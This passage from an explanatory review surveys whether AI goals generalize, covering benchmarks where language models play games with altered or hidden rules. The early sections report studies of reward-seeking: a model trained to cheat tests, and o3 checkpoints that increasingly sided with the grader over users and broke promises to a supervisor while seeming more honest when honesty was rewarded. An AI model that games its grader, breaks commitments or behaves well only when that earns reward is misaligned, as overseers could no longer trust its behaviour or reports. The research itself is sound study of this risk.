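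Agents also often stayed attracted to features of the first object after training on the second, even if the second object didn't have them. When the objects shared a feature, agents valued it more and learned less about the second object's new features. Retraining therefore doesn't necessarily replace an old goal with a new one. Shape usually influenced these agents more than colour, but Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem, so neither feature matters more in every setting.

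A stronger test would be to find where a maze agent's network encodes its target and change that encoding. If the agent then took a sensible route to a different square, habits would be a poor explanation for its behavior.

### Can more variety teach the wrong goal?

Moving the coin helps because running right no longer earns a reward. That remedy doesn't work against an agent whose goal is the reward itself. Companies train language models with reinforcement learning on many tasks scored by automated graders. A model that knows about such graders could learn to do whatever it thinks they reward. As long as it guesses correctly, it scores as well on any task as a model with the intended goal, so adding tasks doesn't make training favor the intended goal. Choosing tasks by regret doesn't help either, because regret depends on the same scores.

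Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this by changing what models believed about their grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred another, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed. If R is how often a copy uses a style, the measure of reward-seeking is

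R(grader rewards it, users don't want it) − R(grader doesn't reward it, users want it).

The documents describe the users' preferences as well as the grader's, because a model that read only about the grader might adopt the style on the assumption that users wanted it too. The researchers used documents rather than stating the preferences in the prompt, which models may recognize as a test.

They first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, and it usually identified that party correctly. They then applied it to four stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and European law. Their choices changed little when the conflict was between two of the other parties. The shift toward the grader was clear on some coding tasks, but results were mixed on others.

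In another test, the model needed a certain tool to finish its task but had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The documents said that either the grader or OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, and that the other wanted honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
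| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, so an ordinary honesty test could make it look like an improvement. A model like this might also do very well in rule-change experiments, because it would try to lose if it learned that losing now earned the reward. Switching to a new payoff shows that a model can find out what earns reward and act on it, but not that it would do what its designers intended if the two differed.

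Some evidence also comes from inside language models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing the internal representation of the grader in its model Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not replicate the effect. An older essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, so if a model never thought about reward, training has no such thoughts to strengthen.

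*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In its toy model, enough variety allowed reward-seeking to dominate by the end of training even when it was very unlikely at the start. Suppose a model gets 10,000 rounds of training. In a single environment, a trick that works only there can be useful in all 10,000. If the rounds are spread evenly over 100 environments, each such trick can be useful in only 100 rounds, but thinking about the grader can still be useful in all 10,000. Thinking about the grader then has an advantage if what the model learns in one environment carries over to the others.

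*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) could help to test such arguments. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning, and tests it on different models and training set-ups.

The intended goal can also work in every environment, so variety doesn't necessarily favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has an advantage in tasks where the grader rewards something the designers didn't want, such as code that passes the tests by cheating. Højmark and colleagues studied a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained to cheat in this way. They found that the grader's supposed preferences had an effect of 86 percentage points on its coding style, compared with 33 without that training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* says such motivations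 are far from certain to arise, partly because of inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that the unwanted behaviour is allowed there. The model can then earn the reward without going against its instructions, although Højmark and colleagues note that this only partly solves the problem.

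## Can language models play by written rules they have not seen before?

A language model can read the rules of a new game, including its goal, before its first move, so unlike the networks trained on Hex, it can find out that the goal has changed. But its training text covers popular games like chess in great detail, and researchers have long suspected that language models partly recite that text when they play. In *Game Arena* (2026), 11 models from five companies played chess, and all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. That opening is common, but it is also good, so a strong player might choose it too. Recall and skill often lead to the same move in a familiar game, so researchers alter the game to tell them apart.

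### Swapping the knights and bishops

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested four early language models on 11 kinds of task, each in its usual form and in an altered form that needs the same reasoning. In the chess task, models had to decide whether a four-move opening was legal. In the altered form, the knights and bishops swap starting squares. The white knight that usually starts on g1 starts on f1 instead, so its first move can be to g3 but not to f3, a very common first move in ordinary chess. The change is only a level shift, because every piece still moves in the usual way.

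A model might fail only because it overlooked the swap, so the researchers also asked where the knights and bishops start. They included a similar check in every other task. Like the other models, GPT-4 did worse on the altered tasks, even though it usually passed these checks.

Most scores on the altered tasks were better than chance, so the models weren't only repeating memorized answers. But familiarity helped. The models added numbers more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between base 10 and the less familiar bases but didn't close it.

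All four models are now obsolete, and there seem to be no published results for current models on the swapped-piece test. Related chess tests suggest that the problem has become smaller but still exists. According to *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), GPT-3.5 proposed illegal moves in 75% of positions, GPT-4o in 41% and GPT-5 in 34%. GPT-5 ran at its lowest reasoning setting, so it had little opportunity to work through each position. Newer models also had trouble with atomic chess in Co and Konuganti's tests.

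Even a change that preserves a position's logic can mislead a model. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a chess position in which swapping the colours gave White the advantage that Black had held. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated both versions as 4.5 pawns in Black's favour, while DeepSeek Chat correctly reversed its rating. This case was chosen to illustrate an error, so it doesn't show how common such errors are.

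### Following the rules of 35 games

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested whether models can apply rules exactly, without asking them to play well. The researchers gave four models the full descriptions of 35 games, written in the Game Description Language, and compared their answers with those of a program that applies the rules without error.

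The table shows how often each model's answer was exactly right, averaged over the games.

| Model | Give the state after one move | List all legal moves | Give the state after five moves | Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.6% | 83.9% | 73.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.6% | 69.1% | 59.1% | 46.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80.6% | 71.1% | 38.9% | 34.7% |
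| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 14.1% | 13.3% | 9.6% |

This measure is strict because one wrong fact makes the whole answer wrong. The researchers also measured overlap, the number of correct facts in an answer divided by the number of distinct facts that appear in either the answer or the solution. If a position has 20 legal moves and a model lists 19 of them plus an illegal one, the overlap is 19/21, or about 90%, but the answer isn't exact.

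In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the exact next state in 85% of cases but a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 15%. A model can update the state by changing a few facts and copying the rest, but to list the legal moves it has to check every piece. The low score on legal moves is consistent with Lehrach and colleagues' study, where the same model forfeited most of its games of generalized chess.

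Errors also build up over several moves. If Gemini 2.5 Pro made independent errors at its one-move rate, it would get the state exactly right after five moves about 80% of the time (0.956⁵). It did so 73.4% of the time, perhaps partly because it first had to work out the starting position from the rules.

Some of the errors were in formatting rather than reasoning. In the game Battlebrushes, Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly worked out the right facts but put the brackets in the wrong places. Its five-move answers in that game had an average overlap of 30% and were exact 30% of the time, so every answer was either perfect or scored zero. The game lowered the model's average over all 35 games by at most two percentage points.

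### Disguised names

The descriptions used meaningful names, so a model might have relied on what it already knew about a word like "rook" instead of reading the rules. Świechowski and colleagues therefore replaced every name except the language's keywords in three different ways. A fact about who holds a key, for example, might change like this:

```
Original:          (holds blue key)
Random strings:    (k7qzp w3xd8 r90bt)
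Placeholder terms: (term1 term2 term3)
Dictionary words:  (chair forest lamp)
```

The table shows how often the models then gave the exact state after five moves.

| Model | Original names | Random strings | Placeholder terms | Dictionary words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.4% | 64.3% | 58.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.1% | 41.1% | 42.7% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38.9% | 7.9% | 8.3% | 1.4% |
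| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.3% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

Dictionary words lowered accuracy the most for every model. The researchers suggest that models get confused when a word's everyday meaning conflicts with its role in the rules. Random strings and placeholder terms have no everyday meaning, but placeholder terms look so similar that a model may mix them up, which could explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with random strings. The disguise lowered the two Gemini models' accuracy more as the number of moves grew. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, placeholder terms lowered accuracy by 9 percentage points after one move and 18 after ten.

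Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild. That is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was still exactly right more than half the time, but GPT-OSS 120B's successes fell by at least three quarters. The better models could evidently work from the rules alone, while the weaker ones relied heavily on familiar names.

The disguise changes the names in a game but not its rules, so a model that recognized tic-tac-toe behind the random strings could still use what it remembered about the game. To test whether a model follows unfamiliar rules, researchers have to give it a rule that conflicts with what it expects.

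### Rules that look like mistakes

One of the 35 games accidentally provided such a test. In Farmers, players grow and trade goods. Facts in the Game Description Language disappear after each move unless a rule keeps them, and the game's author had apparently forgotten two of these rules. Under the rules as written, a player who buys or grows one kind of item loses any goods of other kinds.

The models behaved as if the missing rules were there and kept the goods. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed out the gap when asked whether the description contained mistakes. It could therefore tell the written rules from the rules it expected, but it still applied the expected ones when simulating the game.

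In the small checkers games, the rules drop facts about white squares after the first move, but models kept those facts. In Battlebrushes, models proposed diagonal moves although the rules allow movement in only four directions.

Someone who writes a faulty rule may want the model to fix it without saying so, but in a rule-change experiment the odd rule is deliberate. A model might treat "the player who completes a line loses" as a mistake too. Świechowski and colleagues didn't test this, since none of their four tasks required the model to use the rules about winning.

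Written rules can also be incomplete, which can make a model look as if it misunderstood a rule it was never given. *GENSTRAT* (2026) has language models play card games from rulebooks while a program runs the games. Thirty-two of the rulebooks omit a detail that only the program specifies, such as which card a player must discard. Excluding the games with each kind of omission changed no model's rating by more than 0.28 chips per game, and models changed rank only with others in the same tier.

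### Inventing games and training opponents

Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games*, tested actual play in games that no model could have read about. Their benchmark, gg-bench, was built in four steps:

1. OpenAI's o1 wrote 1,000 rulebooks for two-player games and then a program to run each one.
2. The researchers discarded games that crashed, never ended or needed too much computation.
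3. For each remaining game, they trained an opponent by self-play for a million steps and saved copies at four stages.
4. They matched every pair of copies in six games, kept the game only if one copy won more than 80% against another, and made the loser of the most lopsided pair the language model's opponent.

The last step was meant to ensure that each opponent could be beaten. The winning copies won 91% of their games on average. But over only six games, two equally skilled players would produce a score of 5–1 or 6–0 about 22% of the time if there were no draws, and four copies make six pairs, so some games may have passed this step by luck.

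Filtering left 126 games. More than a third were about choosing and combining numbers, up from a fifth before filtering. The share of combat games fell from 31% to 9%, probably because their rules for winning are harder to program. The researchers checked ten of the games by hand, and all ten programs matched their rulebooks.

At each turn, the language model received the rulebook, the current state, and a list of legal moves with an explanation of each. The opponent chose its moves by simulating 100 continuations. Each model played 30 rounds of every game.

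| Model | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.5% |
| o3-mini | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32.5% |
| o1 | 36.3% |

The last three are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. They won more than three times as often as the others, which suggests that planning was a major obstacle. Most of GPT-4o's failures were losses to its opponent, and only a small share came from invalid moves. The model with the best score, o1, also wrote the games, which may have given it an advantage, for example if it tends to invent games that suit its own way of reasoning.

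No gg-bench scores seem to have been published for the models of late 2026, so the benchmark can't show how much they have improved. The gap between ordinary and reasoning models also appears in *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), which uses arcade games from the General Video Game AI framework. Ordinary models almost never won, while Gemini 3 Flash won about 80–100% of its attempts in the games it could win. The exception was a version of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle where one wrong push can make a level impossible. No language model had made much progress on Boulderdash.

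### Three abilities in one small game

The gg-bench game Isolation shows what a win rate combines. Players take turns claiming squares in a row of 13, but may not claim a square next to one already taken. A player wins by leaving the opponent without a legal move. In this position, it is X's turn.

```
1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10 11 12 13
.  .  O  .  .  .  X  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

X's only winning move is 11, the mirror image of O's last move. That leaves squares 1, 5, 9 and 13 open. Playing one of them doesn't block another, so the players will make exactly four more moves and X will make the last one.

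Now suppose that a player who leaves the opponent without a move loses. Choosing square 11 becomes a certain loss for X, who should choose 10 or 12 instead. After 10, the players can still claim 1, 5 and either 12 or 13, so O has to make the third and last move and loses.

X's choice can therefore reveal which ability is missing under the reversed rule:

| X's move | What it suggests under the reversed rule |
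|---|---|
| 4 | X doesn't understand which moves are legal |
| 1, 5, 9 or 13 | X understands the moves but has chosen badly, since these lose under either goal |
| 11 | X may be skilfully pursuing the old goal |
| 10 or 12 | X may be skilfully pursuing the new goal |

A single move doesn't prove that a player understood the rules, because the player could have chosen that square by chance. gg-bench gives models a list of legal moves, so it mostly doesn't test whether they can work out which moves are legal. Its win rates reflect both understanding the goal and planning, since a model that misread the goal would lose just as a poor planner would.

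### Understanding a rulebook

LudoBench, which is unrelated to Ludii, focuses on understanding. It was introduced in *LLMs as Rules Oracles* (Peper, Gandra and colleagues, 2026) and has 638 questions about pictures of five published tabletop games, from the simple Kingdomino to Pax Renaissance, which has a 44-page rulebook. The questions are divided into three tiers of difficulty.

In Kingdomino, players build a landscape out of tiles. Connected squares of the same terrain form a territory, which scores its number of squares multiplied by its number of crowns. A Tier 1 question might be how many crowns are visible, which requires no rules. A Tier 2 question might be what the landscape's score is. A Tier 3 question might be which new tile would add the most points, which requires applying the scoring rule to each option.

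The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and compared them with hobbyists who could consult the rulebook.

| Tier | Models' average | Hobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 1: seeing the position | 63% | 96.7% |
| 2: applying the rules | 36% | 89.1% |
| 3: finding the best short plan | 8% | 82.2% |

Gemini 3 Pro was the strongest model overall, but no model reached 13% on Tier 3. The researchers found that models often did worse with pictures of the rulebook's pages than with its text alone, and that they tended to copy the illustrated examples too closely.

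The comparison with people makes the models look somewhat worse than they were, because the models' averages include tests with no rulebook as well as tests with the rulebook as text or images, while the hobbyists always had access to the rules. Many of the models' errors may also come from misreading the picture, since they answered more than a third of the Tier 1 questions incorrectly. LudoBench shows that these models did not reliably judge a real tabletop, but it doesn't isolate their ability to understand a written rule. Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

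### Choosing good moves

*Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026) tests how well models choose moves in a game that Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, keeps secret. The game is a puzzle-oriented variant of a well-known one. Epoch AI played random games to reach mid-game positions and kept 100 that have a single best move. The model receives each position as text and submits one move. An illegal move counts as wrong.

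Keeping the game secret makes it harder for developers to train models on similar material, as they sometimes do for popular benchmarks. But because Epoch AI doesn't publish the prompt, the positions or the models' answers, outsiders can't check how fully the prompt explains the rules or whether a wrong move would have been right in the original game. A score can show that a model chooses good moves in the variant, but not why a model with a low score fails.

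Epoch AI also tested models on a much longer task, playing part of the card-based adventure game Earthborne Rangers. This part takes an experienced person two to four hours. The models received the rulebook, a card database and a map. They played the same part up to 30 times and could take notes between attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 all scored far below an expert's 20 out of 21, and none improved with practice.

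Epoch AI reports, however, that since the release of GPT-6 Astra, the best models have scored above the median person on average and have occasionally matched the top human players. This is the clearest evidence that current models can play a long game well from its rulebook. But Earthborne Rangers is a published game, so some of the models' training text may have discussed it. The test also keeps the game's usual goal.

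### Telling a model to lose

We lack good evidence on whether language models play well when the goal of a familiar game is reversed, as in Antichess or misère games. Alam's study comes closest, but it only tested whether models could identify who had won or lost on finished boards. Its results for step-by-step reasoning are still useful because they separate skill from the goal unusually well.

The table shows how often three models answered correctly in Reversi, where the player with fewer pieces wins under the reversed rule. The last column gives the results for prompts with the neutral tags KAP and POM.

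| Model | How it answered | Ordinary rule | Reversed rule | Reversed rule, neutral tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Immediately | 61.3% | 41.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Step by step | 85.8% | 20.7% | 84.4% |
| Molmo2-8B | Immediately | 82.2% | 41.4% | 60.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | Step by step | 92.0% | 42.2% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Immediately | 95.7% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Step by step | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |

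Reasoning made the small Qwen model much better under the ordinary rule and much worse under the reversed one. It got better at comparing the numbers of pieces but usually still named the winner under the ordinary rule, a small example of capability generalizing while the goal does not. With neutral tags in place of the word "winner", it was right 84.4% of the time, so it could count the pieces and apply the reversed rule when that word wasn't used.

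The stronger models hardly had this problem once they reasoned. Across all four games and under both rules, GPT-5.2 was right at least 99% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at least 95%. Failing to understand a reversed rule is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for current models. But to play, they must also judge unfinished positions, and what they know about good moves comes mostly from the ordinary game. In Isolation, for instance, a model might understand that making the last move loses and still mirror its opponent as it would in the ordinary game.

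Alam also trained small models on these questions. Training on one rule improved their answers under that rule but worsened them under the opposite rule. Reinforcement learning did less damage than training directly on the correct answers. Models trained on tic-tac-toe and Reversi under both rules also improved at two games they hadn't trained on, Connect Four and Dots and Boxes. As with KataGo's varied komi, training under several goals seems to teach a model to check which goal applies.

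Wu and colleagues reversed part of the goal in the card game SET. Each card has four features, such as colour and number of symbols, and three cards form a set if each feature is either the same on all of them or different on all of them. In the altered game, exactly two of the three cards must have the same number of symbols. The early models were again worse at completing sets under this rule. Each puzzle needed only one card, so this test also doesn't show whether a model can pursue an altered goal over many moves.

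The puzzle game Baba Is You requires longer plans, and its goals can change during play. The rules appear in each level as word blocks that the player can push. If the blocks form "FLAG IS WIN", the player wins by touching the flag. If the player replaces FLAG with ROCK, the rock becomes the goal and touching the flag no longer wins. *Baba is LLM* (van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn, 2025) found that language models struggled with these changes, even after fine-tuning on data from the game. One difficulty was distinguishing a word from the object it names, such as the word ROCK from a rock that the player can push.

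The company Quesma (2026) repeated its Baba Is You test in August 2026 and reported that recent versions of Grok, Gemini Flash and DeepSeek did much better than earlier ones. It looked for signs that the models already knew the solutions and found none. These models can apparently plan around rules that change during a level, including the rule for winning. But a player in Baba Is You changes the goal to make winning easier, whereas in a misère game the model would have to avoid the result it has learned to seek.

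## Can agents work out rules and goals that nobody tells them?

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. Players have to work out what the controls do, which objects matter and how to win. DeepMind's AdA also had to discover hidden rules, but its researchers told it the goal. The best language model scored 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one version of the test and 99.9% on another.

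### Games without instructions

The technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys or an undo button, or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. In the standard test, the model is told that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It finds out that it has won a level when the game moves on to the next one.

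Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that a player may win by accident, and later levels combine more of the game's mechanics. The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked pairs of games for similarity. If a single program could solve both games and was at most half as long as two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

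A corridor like the one in the section on proxies is a small example. The agent, A, can step left or right.

```
Level 1:   A  .  .  .  C
Level 2:   .  C  A  .  .
```

Suppose the agent clears level 1 by walking right. It may have won by reaching C or by reaching the end of the corridor. In level 2, C is one step to the left and the end of the corridor is two steps to the right. If the agent tries the end of the corridor first, it takes two steps right, sees that nothing happens and takes three steps back to C, winning in five actions instead of one.

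### Counting actions

The score depends on how many actions an agent uses compared with people who were also new to the game. For each level,

S = min(1.15, h / a)²,

where a is the agent's number of actions and h is the human baseline. Ten members of the public tried each game, and h is the median among those who completed the level. Thinking and using tools don't count as actions.

If people need 20 actions for a level, an agent that uses 25 scores (20/25)² = 64%, and one that uses 40 scores 25%. The official test stops an agent once it has used five times the human baseline, so completing a level is worth at least 4%. The agent that tried the wrong end of the corridor first would score exactly that. (The technical report gives the highest possible level score as 115%, although the formula it prints would allow 1.15² = 132%.)

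Each level's weight equals its number, so later levels count more. The table gives a worked example for an invented game with five levels.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 2 |
| 3 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 3 |
| 4 | 30 | Stopped at 150 | 0% | 4 |
| 5 | 30 | Not reached | 0% | 5 |

The agent's score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or about 20%. Each game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%.

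ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 100% in nine months

Twenty-five of the games are public. ARC Prize tests companies' models on 55 others, called semi-private, and keeps another 55 for a competition. The games it holds back are harder than the public ones and mostly use different mechanics.

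The table shows ARC Prize's scores for some of the leading models of 2026. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its observations, memory and tools. The standard harness is the same for every company, while the provider's harness also carries over the model's private reasoning from one action to the next.

| Month | Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
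| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The June figure comes from Karten's *Continual Harness*. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize released on December 4.

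According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels in OpenAI's harness, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The baseline includes only testers who completed the level, so Astra was beating the more successful ones. It also cost far more. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses. A score based on actions doesn't include the cost of long thinking before each move.

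The competition has stricter rules: programs must run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't call the companies' largest models. Faisal reports that the research group Tufa Labs won with 72.56% and that nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard, which does not decide the prizes. That entry ran a compressed open-weight model with 176 billion parameters on one graphics card and had nine hours to play.

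### How the early models went wrong

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by two models that had scored below 0.5%. AI tools compared the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game, and a person checked the findings.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but not how it helped reach the goal. In one game, the player has to turn a container and pour paint to copy a pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 saw within six actions that one key turned the container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it should use them together to copy the pattern.

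The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, and the two models brought up Tetris, Frogger, Pong and CoinRun in others. They wasted actions testing rules from those games. Świechowski and colleagues similarly found that models filled in missing rules that they expected a game to have. Here the models had no written rules and could correct their mistakes only by seeing how the game responded to their actions.

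Some of the failures followed a success. Opus cleared the first level of a game called ka59 in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The win didn't show whether that belief was right, just as reaching the coin in CoinRun didn't show whether an agent was seeking the coin or only running to the right. Level 2 required pushing objects and matching shapes, and it gave Opus evidence against its theory, but Opus kept the theory and clicked on each target to "fill" it.

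GPT-5.5 tended to have the opposite problem. It considered more explanations, sometimes including the right one, but didn't commit to any of them long enough to make a plan.

### Writing down the game

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that makes a model write its theory of the game as a program. The model first decides which parts of the grid are objects and which of their properties to track. It then writes code that predicts what each action will do, checks the predictions against the results of its past moves, and corrects the code when the predictions are wrong. Once the program matches those results, the model uses it to plan without using up actions in the real game.

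For the corridor, the program might look like this:

```
def step(position, action):
    if action == "KEY1":
        return max(1, position - 1)     # one step left
    if action == "KEY2":
        return min(5, position + 1)     # one step right

possible_goals = [reach_C, reach_right_end]   # both fit level 1
```

The two possible goals imply different results in level 2, so the agent can look for the easiest action that rules one out. Lehrach and colleagues' code world models also planned inside a program, but their language model was given the rules, so it didn't need to experiment.

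Schema scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Reruns account for part of these scores. If Schema scored below 80 on its first run of a game, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result, while human testers were playing for the first time.

Astra did something similar in its notes, without running any code. ARC Prize found that Astra invented a shorthand for each game. One plan was `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`, an ordered list of changes to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by colour number. When ARC Prize let it run code in a separate test, Astra wrote small software libraries. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added programs for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another to check its predictions against what happened.

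The competition entries also relied on records and code. Frieder's agents tested their ideas with short batches of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts. In June, Tufa Labs won an interim prize with a 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that tools designed by the team made this model play worse, and that it did better when it improvised its own.

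An agent can do well without writing a complete program of the game, however. NVIDIA deliberately left that step out of AVO, a system it first built to speed up code for graphics processors. AVO plays the game directly, stores what it has learned, and has a supervisor that suggests a new approach when the main agent gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, it completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions and scored 100%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a simpler system that let the same model search a log of the whole game and write scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. All these systems keep a lasting record that the model can check its ideas against.

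Schema, AVO and Strands Agents were all scored on the public games, which are easier and which anyone can study. To show that a public score proves little, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. The semi-private results are better evidence that models can learn unfamiliar games.

### Does the harness or the model deserve the credit?

ARC Prize originally gave official scores only for models without special harnesses, because a harness can contain its designer's understanding of the games. In an example from the technical report, researchers built a harness for Claude Opus 4.6 after studying three public games. The harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game the model scored 0% with or without it. According to The Decoder, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, argued that a general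 intelligence shouldn't need human guidance for each task when ordinary people don't.

OpenAI replied in July that the standard harness was limiting models' performance. The harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, which is room for at most 42 frames of 4,096 cells each. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old messages instead of dropping them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

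ARC Prize has since reported both kinds of score. For Astra, the harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra did better with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. Constantin also objects to the widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because the two scores came from different harnesses.

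But the harness can't explain the whole improvement. OpenAI gave Sol the same two features, preserved reasoning and summaries, but Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games, while Astra nearly finished the harder ones. Scores also rose from 0.5% to 81.2% between March and December in the standard harness, where no model used its provider's harness.

OpenAI's harness also contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its own thoughts, as the human testers could, so it allows a fairer comparison with people than the standard harness does. The standard harness is better for comparing different companies' models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize expects a future general intelligence to succeed even with that harness. A harness like Schema is harder to classify because, although it contains no information about any particular game, its designers worked out a good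 way to investigate games with hidden rules.

Training can also give a model help that its harness does not. The technical report warns that a company could train a model on large numbers of similar games, and reports a suspicion that this happened, deliberately or not, with the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. Gemini 3 used the right colours for those benchmarks' number codes even though the prompt never mentioned them. A model with such training would have had more practice than a person at working out strange games, but it would still have to discover the rules and goal of each new one for itself.

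### Practice at a longer game

ARC-AGI-3 games take people about 20 minutes at most, and many only a few minutes. Epoch AI's EBR-bench, the Earthborne Rangers test from the previous section, takes much longer to play, and models have to find good strategies instead of hidden rules. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) describes two weaknesses of the models that, as of July, didn't improve over repeated attempts.

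Only the last fifth of the attempts counted, so the models could use the rest to experiment. A good experimenter would have tried many decks of cards, since the best may be worth twice as many points as the worst. But the models used the same type of deck in at least half of their practice attempts. They also took on too much fatigue. Fatigue removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. The decks of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 lasted fewer than 8 rounds, compared with about 15 for an expert and about 5 for a random player.

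Epoch AI then gave the models an experienced player's advice, which helped them achieve only 2 to 3.5 more of the 21 objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

The July scores are out of date because newer models score higher, but the finding about practice may still hold. Epoch AI noted in July that the previous year's gains had come from better first attempts rather than faster learning, and the newer models' higher average scores could have the same cause. In ARC-AGI-3, a model that doesn't learn during play will fail the later levels.

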